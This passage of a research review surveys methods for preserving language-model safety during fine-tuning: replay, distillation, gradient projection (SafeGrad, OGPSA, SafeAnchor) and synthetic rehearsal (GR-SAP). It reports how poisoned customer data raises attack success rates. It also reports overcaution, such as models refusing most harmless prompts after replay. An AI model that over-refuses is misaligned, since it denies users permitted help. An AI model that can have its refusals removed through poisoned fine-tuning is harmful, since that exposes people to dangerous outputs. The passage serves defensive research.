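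DER was also safer than ordinary rehearsal on all three tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. This agrees with the finding from image classifiers that stored logits help when the buffer is small. The mathematics data contained 500 harmful examples, twice the number of safety examples in the buffer. When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 30%, which would be 1,500 harmful examples, DER's ASR was only 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 84.8% for plain fine-tuning.

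DER's ASR stayed low with even smaller buffers. When 10% of the mathematics data was poisoned, it was 2.3% with 250 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. Fifty examples equal 1% of the size of the customer's dataset.

DER's main drawback was over-refusal. Its rates were 14.4% after training on mathematics, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code, while plain fine-tuning gave about 1% in each case. The comparison doesn't include the rate for the safety-trained model before it saw any customer data. DER copies that model's logits, so it may have preserved an existing tendency to over-refuse. In that case, plain fine-tuning would have removed the over-refusal along with the useful refusals.

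### The repeated LwF figures

On these results, LwF best combines a low ASR with few needless refusals. But its ASR is the same with poisoned data as with clean data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). Its scores on mathematics and film reviews are also the same, and only the code score differs.

Adding hundreds of harmful examples is very unlikely to leave three separate rates unchanged to the first decimal place, so one set of results probably appears in both tables by mistake. If the numbers belong to the clean runs, nobody knows how well LwF resisted 10% poisoning, and the over-refusal rates beside them are uncertain too.

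LwF failed with 20% poisoned data, a level that DER withstood. LwF's ASR was 55.6%, which Alssum and colleagues describe as a sudden collapse. They suggest that distillation breaks down when the new data differ too much from what the old model learned. But if the 2.7% figure for 10% poisoning is wrong, the decline may have been gradual.

The experiments with other models give a further reason to prefer DER. On mathematics, Mistral's ASR was 83.7% with plain fine-tuning, 7.1% with DER and 12.5% with LwF. DER reduced the mathematics score from 49.8 to 48.2, while LwF reduced it to 36.6. Gemma's ASR was 4.0% with DER and 11.1% with LwF, and DER again had the better mathematics score. Lisa was safer on Gemma, with an ASR of 0.6%, but it reduced the mathematics score from 30.4 to 21.0.

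### Separating stored answers from stored logits

DER++ trains on both the answers and the logits stored in the buffer, so a good result could be due to either or both. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested all four combinations: neither (plain fine-tuning), stored answers alone (ordinary experience replay, or ER), stored logits alone (DER) and both (DER++).

The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released models that could already follow instructions. Each learned to complete Python code, summarise German news and answer school science questions, one task after another, with 5,000 examples per task. The training mixture for every task also included the same buffer of 500 WildJailbreak examples, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The stored logits came from the model before any of this training.

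The table shows averages over three task orders. The two over-refusal measures use the hard subset of OR-Bench and the XSTest collection of harmless prompts.

| Model and method | ASR | Over-refusal: OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
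| Mistral, DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, ER | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, DER | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, DER++ | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

On Mistral, ER nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused about two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. DER kept the model close to its original behaviour on both measures. DER++ was nearly as safe as ER and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts.

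The effects of the two kinds of training are not additive. On Mistral, training on stored answers lowered the ASR by 68.6 points on its own, but by only 39.6 points when combined with training on stored logits. Part of the reason is that DER had already prevented the increase seen in plain fine-tuning, so there was less left to correct. But DER++ also had a higher ASR than ER, which suggests that adding the stored logits made the model less safe than training on the stored answers alone.

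Scores on the new tasks barely reflected these differences. Mistral's average score for code was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, up from 9.8 before training. A developer who checked only the new tasks and the ASR would choose ER and might not discover until after release that the model refuses many ordinary requests.

The replay runs had 1,032 updates per task and plain fine-tuning had 936, which could have favoured replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore repeated plain fine-tuning with 1,032 updates per task. The ASR was 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama, slightly worse than with 936, so the extra updates do not explain replay's advantage.

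### Why DER gave such different results

In the first study, DER reduced Mistral's ASR to 7.1%. In the second, Mistral still had an ASR of 46.7%. Both studies used roughly the same model family and took their buffers from WildJailbreak, so neither factor explains the difference.

The difference probably comes from the model that supplied the logits, though neither study tested this. Alssum and colleagues used a model they had just trained to refuse harmful requests, and they drew the buffer from the same training dataset. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a released Mistral model that answered 52.1% of harmful requests. DER preserves the earlier model's behavior, which was mostly refusing in the first study and refusing about half the time in the second.

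The Llama results support this explanation. The original Llama had an ASR of 5.8%, which was 4.9% after DER, close to the low rates in the first study. In a smaller test with one task order, Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 2.1% both before training and after DER. So DER produced a safe model whenever the model it copied was safe. The studies also differed in their test prompts, judges, learning rates and number of tasks, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

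Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included a harmful request in the buffer only if the original model already refused it, so all the logits stored for harmful requests came from refusals. DER preserved those refusals but did not train Mistral to refuse the other harmful requests, which it had always answered.

Training on the stored answers keeps rewarding greater confidence, as it does in image classifiers, so ER continues to strengthen refusals that DER would leave unchanged. Over hundreds of requests, the stronger tendency to refuse can spread to similar requests outside the buffer, including ones the model used to answer and some that are harmless.

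The way the researchers averaged the losses probably strengthened this effect. Replayed examples made up only about 9% of the training data, but the researchers averaged the loss on new and stored answers separately within each batch. In a batch with three new examples and one replayed example, the replayed one would count as much as the three new ones combined. The model also made three passes through the data for each task, so it had trained on every stored answer nine times by the end of the sequence.

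### Preserving a model or improving it

ER on Mistral is rehearsal only in a loose sense, because the stored answers came from WildJailbreak rather than from the data Mistral's developers had used, and the resulting model behaved very differently from the original. This use of ER is closer to a second round of safety training run alongside the new tasks.

DER, by contrast, preserved Mistral's original behaviour fairly well, but few companies would want to offer the resulting model to customers.

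Llama, by contrast, was already safe but refused 72.4% of the hard harmless prompts. Plain fine-tuning cut this to 11.1% but raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 5.8% to 38.3%. All three replay methods kept the ASR below its original level. They also preserved the over-refusal, leaving the model refusing more than 70% of the hard harmless prompts.

A developer could separate the two aims by training the model until its refusals and helpfulness are both acceptable, then using DER to preserve that behavior during later fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues did something like this, but they did not report how often their safety-trained model refused harmless prompts before fine-tuning. If the model cannot be improved first, DER++ can correct some of its behavior during fine-tuning, although in these experiments it corrected harmful answers far more effectively than over-refusal.

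### What the buffer teaches about harmless requests

Changing the mix of examples in the buffer reduced over-refusal somewhat. Using DER++ on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared their usual 500-example buffer with one of the same size that was half harmful and half harmless requests, for two task orders.

| Task order | Harmful share of buffer | ASR | Over-refusal: OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
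| Science, summaries, code | 70% | 8.3% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 50% | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 70% | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 50% | 7.9% | 50.0% |

In the second order, using more harmless examples reduced over-refusal by 14.6 points and raised the ASR by only 1.2 points. The trade-off was worse in the first order. Even with the balanced buffer, the model refused about half of the hard harmless prompts, up from 13.0% before training.

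The kind of harmless example may matter as much as the number. The harmful requests in the buffer were plain, while the harmless ones came from a part of WildJailbreak that imitates the elaborate style of attempts to trick a model. XSTest's prompts are short, direct questions with alarming words. A model could fit the buffer by learning to refuse plain requests that sound dangerous and to answer elaborate ones, which would make it fail on XSTest. Alssum and colleagues used plain harmless requests in their safety training. Nobody has tested whether this explains the lower over-refusal in their study, but replaying plain harmless requests would be a simple way to test it.

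### The order of the tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning and DER++ with all six orders of the three tasks. With plain fine-tuning, the final ASR was always higher than the original model's, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama.

The two orders that ended with science questions gave the highest ASR for both models. Llama's ASR rose from 5.8% to only 10.4% when it learned science first, but ended at 47.7% on average when science came last. A company that tested the science data on the original model would therefore have badly underestimated the risk of using them after other training. Later training could also lower the ASR. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% after two tasks to 57.9% after the third, which was code.

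The damage did not require varied tasks either. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them in sequence, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

With DER++, order made little difference to the ASR, which stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama. The low rates mostly carried over to other collections of harmful requests. The exception was the toxic prompts from OR-Bench, where Llama's average ASR was 4.7% after DER++ and 4.1% before training, so replay preserved its safety on those prompts but did not improve it.

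### Does safety depend on preserving the refusal direction?

Some researchers have looked for a way to monitor safety inside a model. As it processes a prompt, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in many models depends heavily on a single direction in these activations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used their method for finding it:

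1. Average the activations at one layer over a set of harmful prompts.
2. Do the same for a set of harmless prompts.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the refusal direction, r. One can test its importance by removing the part of every activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (⟨r, x⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩) r

If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. If fine-tuning were safe whenever it left this direction unchanged, researchers could check safety by measuring an angle, which takes less work than judging hundreds of answers.

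The experiments showed no such relationship. A similarity of 1 to the original direction means no rotation. The last column gives the share of Llama's refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction.

| Method | Similarity: Mistral | ASR: Mistral | Similarity: Llama | Llama refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 69% |
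| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 65% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 6% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 71% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 54% |

On Mistral, plain fine-tuning and ER rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but plain fine-tuning produced the least safe model and ER the safest. DER and DER++ both preserved the direction closely, but their ASRs were very different. A large rotation shows that training has changed how the model represents harmful requests, but not whether the change made the model safer.

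After ER, Llama's refusals hardly depended on the direction. Removing it from the original model eliminated 69% of refusals, while removing the corresponding direction after ER eliminated only 6%. Runs with different random seeds gave similar results. ER may have led the model to refuse through a different mechanism, or the relevant direction may have moved to another layer. The experiment covered only one layer per model and 60 harmful prompts, so it could not distinguish these possibilities.

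## Gradient constraints return in language models, 2025 to 2026

A-GEM protected refusals much less well when customers' data were poisoned. It also can't repair existing damage, because it uses stored examples only to block updates. Some newer methods keep the projection but also train on the safety examples. Others use projection to protect something else, or try to prevent gradients from conflicting.

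### SafeGrad: projection and rehearsal together

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, considered a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and has about 100 trusted safety examples of its own. They first measured how much the two kinds of data conflict, using the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

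| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

On average, clean data did not conflict with the safety data, and the conflict grew with the share of harmful examples. SafeGrad handles it as follows at every update:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of customer data and the gradient s on a batch of safety examples.
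2. If ⟨g, s⟩ is negative, remove the conflicting part of g with A-GEM's projection formula. Otherwise keep g unchanged.
3. Add ρs to the result and update the weights. The number ρ sets the weight of the safety data and was 1 in the main experiments.

SafeGrad adds a third step, absent from A-GEM, that changes the safety loss. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises differences between the copy's probabilities and those of the model being trained on the safety examples, using the same formula as CLEAR's cloning loss.

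In the two-weight model, SafeGrad takes the same first step as A-GEM and then computes the same projected gradient, (0.9, −0.9). Adding the old task's gradient, (−0.2, −0.2), gives (0.7, −1.1). The weights move to (1.73, 0.11), and the old loss falls from 0.02 to about 0.013. It keeps falling by 36% per step until training ends at (0, 2). Rehearsal also reaches this point, but only after the old loss temporarily rises.

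In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews using 1,000 examples, some of which they had replaced with harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Average accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary rehearsal | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
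| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

With 5% harmful data, ordinary rehearsal was as safe as SafeGrad, but only SafeGrad stayed safe as that share grew. It also worked on larger models, with an average harmful score of 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

SafeGrad needed few safety examples when 10% of the training data was harmful. Its harmful score was 4.6% with ten examples and 3.5% with 20, and adding more did not lower it further. With ten examples, the score was 31.5% when SafeGrad trained on the refusals themselves instead of the original model's probabilities. DER's stored logits had a similar advantage over labels when buffers were small. However, the safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts all came from versions of one public dataset, BeaverTails, so ten examples might protect much less well against kinds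 of harm that the dataset lacks.

### How much the projection contributes

With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7% for ordinary rehearsal, 11.7% for SafeGrad trained on refusals, and 4.4% for SafeGrad trained on the original model's probabilities. The 21-point drop between the first two may not come from the projection alone, because SafeGrad also gives safety examples more weight. It uses a separate batch of them at every update, whereas ordinary rehearsal mixed 100 of them into the customer's 1,000 examples.

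Adding the safety gradient without first projecting the customer's gradient would separate the two effects, but Yi and colleagues report no such run. Hess and colleagues made a similar comparison with image classifiers and found that A-GEM's projection added nothing to rehearsal. However, they projected the combined gradient, which conflicts with the buffer less often than the new task's gradient alone, so the question is still open for language models.

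### When customer data contradict the safety data

In the one-weight model, where the new data directly contradict the old, A-GEM stopped at w = 0.8 because the projection removed every update after the first. SafeGrad removes the customer's gradient in the same way, but the safety gradient then moves the weight back towards its old value of 1. This restores the old behaviour, and the model learns nothing from the new data.

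A network with many weights can learn to classify film reviews without learning the harmful examples, which is what a company wants if the contradictory examples are poisoned. But a customer may have a good reason to change the old behaviour. For example, a security firm might want to stop a model from refusing harmless questions about malware. SafeGrad treats the original model's outputs as correct, so it would probably hinder this change if the safety examples included similar questions. Yi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

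### OGPSA: protecting general ability from safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied projection to the problem that InstructGPT's pretraining mix had addressed. In their experiments, safety was the new task and general ability was the old behaviour to protect. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), works as follows:

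1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect, and compute the gradient of the loss on each set.
2. Convert these gradients into directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Drop any gradient that adds almost nothing to the earlier ones.
3. Remove from each safety gradient g its part along every direction: g̃ = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ
4. Recompute the directions every few updates, because they change as the model trains.

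GEM corrects an update only if it would raise an old loss, while OGPSA also removes the part of a safety update that would have improved general ability. In the earlier example with a new gradient of (1, 0) and past gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), GEM changed the update to (0.5, 0.5). OGPSA would cancel the update, because the two past gradients are independent and together span the whole two-dimensional space. In a model with billions of weights, removing two directions leaves far more room for learning.

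The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safe answers and then on preferences between answers, using 10,000 safety examples. OGPSA protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. The replay runs instead mixed in 10,000 general examples. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four.

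| Model and method | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, plain safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, replay | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, plain safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
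| Llama, replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

On Qwen, OGPSA prevented nearly all the loss in instruction following and left the model about as safe as plain safety training did. On Llama, it prevented about 60% of the loss and left the model somewhat less safe. Replay also preserved general ability but left both models much less safe, perhaps because half of its examples were unrelated to safety.

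Sun and colleagues also report that OGPSA raised the average gain over ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures average the percentage change on each test, so the test with the smallest scores has an outsized influence. For Llama, the difference between 0.28% and 3.28% correct on SimpleQA counts as a difference of 158 percentage points. Without SimpleQA, Llama's average gain would be higher with plain safety training than with OGPSA. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

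OGPSA protects only the abilities that its reference examples represent. In a test on Qwen with preference training alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57 without projection. Protecting only helpfulness left it at 1.94, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.17 but lowered instruction following. The number of examples mattered less, since 50 per ability preserved the SimpleQA score as well as 200 did. Directions that were never updated gave a score of 1.50, no better than training without projection.

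### SafeAnchor: several domains in sequence

Guo and colleagues designed SafeAnchor to limit the loss of safety that built up as Llama-2-7B-Chat learned medicine, law and code in turn. It projects in the opposite direction to OGPSA, keeping updates from new domains away from directions that matter for safety:

1. Before the first domain, compute a gradient for each of 500 safety examples and find the directions in which these gradients are strongest. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of their variation, out of 131,072 possible ones in the layers that Guo and colleagues examined.
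2. During training, remove most of each domain gradient's part along those directions. If Πg is that part, the update uses g − (1 − α)Πg, where α is between 0 and 1 and is smaller in layers that matter more for safety.
3. Add an anchor loss, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples since the end of the previous domain.
4. After each domain, test the model on 200 separate harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of the original rate, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data.
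5. Recompute the safety directions and merge them with the earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table shows the results for Llama after all three domains. Its original safety score was 91.4.

| Parts included | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection (α = 0) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection adjusted for each layer | 82.4 | 60.8 |
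| Anchor loss added | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Triggered replay added | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection accounts for most of the improvement, and adjusting it for each layer recovered more than half of the domain performance lost under full projection. The anchor loss added 1.3 points and replay added 1.5. Either could have a larger effect on its own, because the researchers added them only after projection had prevented most of the damage. Replay also ran after only three of the 15 domain stages in five repeated runs.

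For comparison, mixing 10% safety data into each domain gave a safety score of 64.8, and SafeGrad gave 67.4. After two more domains, finance and science, SafeAnchor scored 81.6, SafeGrad 54.3 and plain fine-tuning 24.9. SafeGrad may have been at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues state that they recomputed its safety gradient for each domain, and if they did so only once per domain instead of at every update, the gradient would soon have been out of date.

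The evidence for SafeAnchor needs independent confirmation. It comes from one study of two 7-billion-parameter models, and a table in that study gives the same domain score, 61.4, after the first, second and third domains. The study describes this score as an average over medicine, law and code, so it should have changed as the model learned law and code. The study also used no poisoned data, so it didn't test whether projection still works when a domain directly contradicts the safety examples.

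### Why a safe direction may not stay safe

All these projection methods assume that training can avoid the directions that matter for safety and still learn the new task. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) questions this assumption. In five Llama and Qwen models, the directions of safety training affected both useful and harmful behaviour, and the study found no region of the weights that served safety alone. This would explain why full projection in SafeAnchor lowered the domain score by 4.4 points. Projection can still be useful, but stronger protection is likely to reduce how much the model learns of the new task.

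*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theoretical objection. Even if the first updates avoid the safety directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can gradually turn later ones towards them. The predicted loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would do 16 times as much damage. Intuitively, the fourth power arises because a steady sideways acceleration produces a displacement proportional to the square of time, and near a minimum the loss of alignment grows with the square of that displacement.

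This objection applies most strongly to methods that choose their directions once. OGPSA failed when its directions were fixed, which is consistent with the objection, although OGPSA protects general ability rather than safety. SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every update and also moves the model back towards its original behaviour, so it can correct some of this drift. SafeAnchor recomputes its directions only between domains, and its safety score still fell by about two points per domain.

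The optimiser is another source of error. SafeGrad and SafeAnchor both train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. In the two-weight example, the projected gradient (0.9, −0.9) leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation. If the optimiser halved the second entry, the update would become (0.9, −0.45) and raise the old loss again.

### Encouraging gradients to agree

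Meta-experience replay (MER) is designed to prevent conflicts between gradients instead of correcting them, but the original version was slow. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to large batches. After every 500 batches, this version keeps only one tenth of the change those batches made to the weights. This adds almost no overhead to ordinary replay.

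The experiments used Llama-type models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, pretrained on English, then French, then German. A longer sequence added Arabic and Japanese. Each language supplied 100 billion tokens, and replayed earlier text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. The replay buffer was stored on disk, so it could hold all the earlier text, and the main limit was computing time.

Both replay and the periodic move back towards earlier weights made learning more stable and reduced forgetting, across model sizes and in both language sequences. Replaying 25% old text was a better use of computation than training a larger model, but increasing the share from 25% to 50% was not. Abbes and colleagues tested pretraining, not safety. Learning French doesn't require a model to unlearn English, so their results are weak evidence of how these methods would work on data that contradict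 a model's refusals.

### Leaving out the most damaging examples

Bach and colleagues looked for the individual training examples that do the most damage. They selected 3,000 examples from Dolly in three ways: by largest gradient, by closeness to the median gradient, and at random. They then fine-tuned two aligned models on each set.

| Examples used | ASR: Qwen2.5-7B | ASR: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
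| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly ordinary tasks with short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 for those near the median. Aligned models tend to give longer answers, so these examples require a large change in style. In TRACE, training on short answers similarly weakened mathematical reasoning. Gradient size was only part of the problem. In a longer sequence of four tasks, limiting gradient size reduced Qwen's average ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing examples near the median, which requires no safety data, reduced ASR to 10.2%.

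*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by contrast, reports that random examples and examples from the top and bottom of a gradient ranking all damaged safety to a similar degree. That study tested whether a few examples with conflicting gradients cause the damage, so it may have ranked examples differently from Bach and colleagues. Its results suggest that removing the worst examples doesn't reliably make a harmless dataset safe to train on.

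### The cost of extra gradients

The time and memory these methods need depend mainly on how often they compute an extra gradient and whether they keep a second model loaded. The figures below compare each method with plain training in the same study. SafeGrad's figure is memory multiplied by time, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Extra computation | Cost relative to plain training |
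|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad, trained on refusals | Safety gradient at every update | 2.0 times |
| SafeGrad, trained on the original model's probabilities | The same, plus a frozen copy of the model | 3.8 times |
| OGPSA | Reference gradients every few updates | 1.6 times |
| SafeAnchor | Projection at every update, new directions after each domain | About 1.3 times |
| Bach and colleagues' selection | Gradients for individual training examples | About 1.5 times |

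Replay also adds training time. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, mixing in 10,000 general examples took 2.2 times as long as plain safety training, which made OGPSA the faster choice. But if a few hundred safety examples are enough, ordinary rehearsal adds little to fine-tuning time. With 5% harmful data, rehearsal matched SafeGrad's safety, so SafeGrad's extra computation is easiest to justify when a company expects heavily poisoned data and can't filter it out.

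## Language models as the source of their own rehearsal data, 2024 to 2026

Rehearsal and most projection methods need examples of the behaviour they are meant to protect. For safety, these are hard to get because most developers who release a model's weights don't release its alignment data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned four released models, of which only OLMo2 came with its training data. Anyone using the other three has no original examples to store in a buffer.

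A language model can write its own replay examples, as LAMOL showed in 2019. LAMOL trains the model to produce these examples on demand, but developers of released chat models usually don't. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to get useful replay data from models that lack this training.

### Self-synthesized rehearsal

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, split the work between two versions of the same model:

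1. The original model, from before any of the new tasks, reads two examples of an earlier task and writes a similar one with an answer.
2. The latest model, which has learned that task, replaces the answer with its own.
3. A clustering program groups the results by similarity and keeps those nearest the centre of each group, so that the final set is varied and typical.

The original model writes the examples because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

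The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on sequences of five and ten tasks, with 2,000 examples per task. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers. The five-task figures are averages over three task orders.

| Method | Five tasks: final score | Five tasks: backward transfer | Ten tasks: final score | Ten tasks: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
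| Plain fine-tuning | 19.0 | −42.4 | 17.3 | −53.6 |
| Rehearsal, 1% real examples | 49.7 | −4.0 | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| Rehearsal, 10% real examples | 50.3 | −3.0 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Self-synthesized rehearsal | 52.2 | −0.8 | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| Joint training | 53.1 | – | 64.7 | – |

Generated examples worked better here than using a tenth of the real ones. This may be because the model generated the rehearsed answers itself, so training on them changes it very little. A real answer may be worded differently from the model's even when both are correct, and the model then has to learn the new wording.

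The method still used 1% of the real data, or 20 examples per task, as demonstrations. Someone without any alignment data would have to write these by hand. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a related approach that uses a model to reconstruct its own general instruction data and mixes the result with data from a new domain.

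### GR-SAP: recovering the requests a model refuses

Fang and colleagues designed GR-SAP, short for generative replay for safety alignment preservation, to work without any real examples:

1. **Generate requests.** A prompt tells the model that it has refused a specific request on some topic, such as cybercrime, and asks it to repeat the request. The researchers also write the first few words of the model's reply, so that it continues by stating a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, which gives more than 19,000 requests.
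2. **Filter them.** A program removes the requests that a small language model finds most and least predictable, because these tend to be noise or trivial. It also removes near-duplicates and requests that have little to do with their topic.
3. **Answer and revise.** The model answers each remaining request, and a separate safety classifier called WildGuard checks the answers. If WildGuard flags an answer as unsafe, the researchers give the model the same request again, tell it that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse. The refusal replaces the unsafe answer.
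4. **Mix.** The synthetic examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Where there are enough revised answers, they make up half of the synthetic examples, although WildGuard typically flagged less than 10% of the whole set.

Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on one high-end GPU, and the same data can serve many fine-tuning jobs.

### Request mismatch and answer mismatch

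Synthetic data can differ from the original alignment data in its requests or its answers. Fang and colleagues separate these differences using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. CLEAR's cloning loss has the same form. If the original data have requests x drawn from D and answers drawn from μ, while the synthetic data have requests drawn from D̂ and answers drawn from the model's own distribution P, then

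KL(original ‖ synthetic) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ(·|x) ‖ P(·|x))]

The average is over the original requests. The first term is the request mismatch and the second is the answer mismatch.

The request mismatch is large when the synthetic data contain little of something the original data covered. Suppose half of the original requests concerned fraud and half concerned weapons, and the synthetic requests have the same distribution as the originals within each topic. The mismatch is zero if the synthetic requests are also split evenly between the topics, but about 1.6 if only 1% of them concern fraud.

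Fang and colleagues compared the unprocessed synthetic data for OLMo2 with its original safety data, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The synthetic requests scored 0.46 and the answers 0.65, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.24 for three public safety datasets. The synthetic data were therefore closer to the original than the public datasets were, but the requests still differed considerably, although Fang and colleagues describe this mismatch as minimal.

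They assume that the answer mismatch is negligible because large language models are powerful enough to fit their training data. But a model that can fit its data doesn't necessarily do so, and later training may also have changed its answers. The similarity of OLMo2's answers is some evidence for the assumption, but outsiders can't check it for a model whose alignment data is secret. The equation also describes the data before revision, because some answers no longer come from P after WildGuard's intervention.

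### Results for the four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless tasks: solving two sets of mathematics problems, completing sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering medical exam questions. They then measured the share of unsafe answers to requests from four safety datasets. The table shows averages over the five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, which the researchers mixed in at the same 10% after removing answers labelled unsafe.

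| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Mixing OLMo2's original safety data into its fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 0.60%, the same as before fine-tuning. GR-SAP's synthetic data gave 0.50%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. This is the study's only direct comparison between synthetic and original alignment data. The result is encouraging, but fine-tuning without safety data raised OLMo2's score by only 0.35 percentage points, so there was little damage to prevent.

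Rehearsing BeaverTails left three of the four models much less safe than fine-tuning without safety data did. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noisy, poorly checked answers in the dataset. A dataset's reputation as safety data doesn't guarantee that rehearsing it will protect a particular model.

### How much of the improvement came from memory

The results for the other three models involve more than preservation. With GR-SAP, each of them ended up safer than it had been before fine-tuning, which a faithful copy of its earlier behaviour could not achieve. Fang and colleagues tested the stages of the method on Llama3, whose harmful score before fine-tuning was 3.73%:

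| Safety examples mixed in | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Raw requests and answers | 5.91% |
| Filtered requests | 5.99% |
| Filtered requests, flagged answers removed | 4.99% |
| Filtered requests, flagged answers revised | 0.58% |

The raw data, the purest form of generative replay, improved the score by only 0.37 points, less than the variation between runs. Removing the flagged answers undid about half of the damage from fine-tuning, and revising them lowered the score far below its original level.

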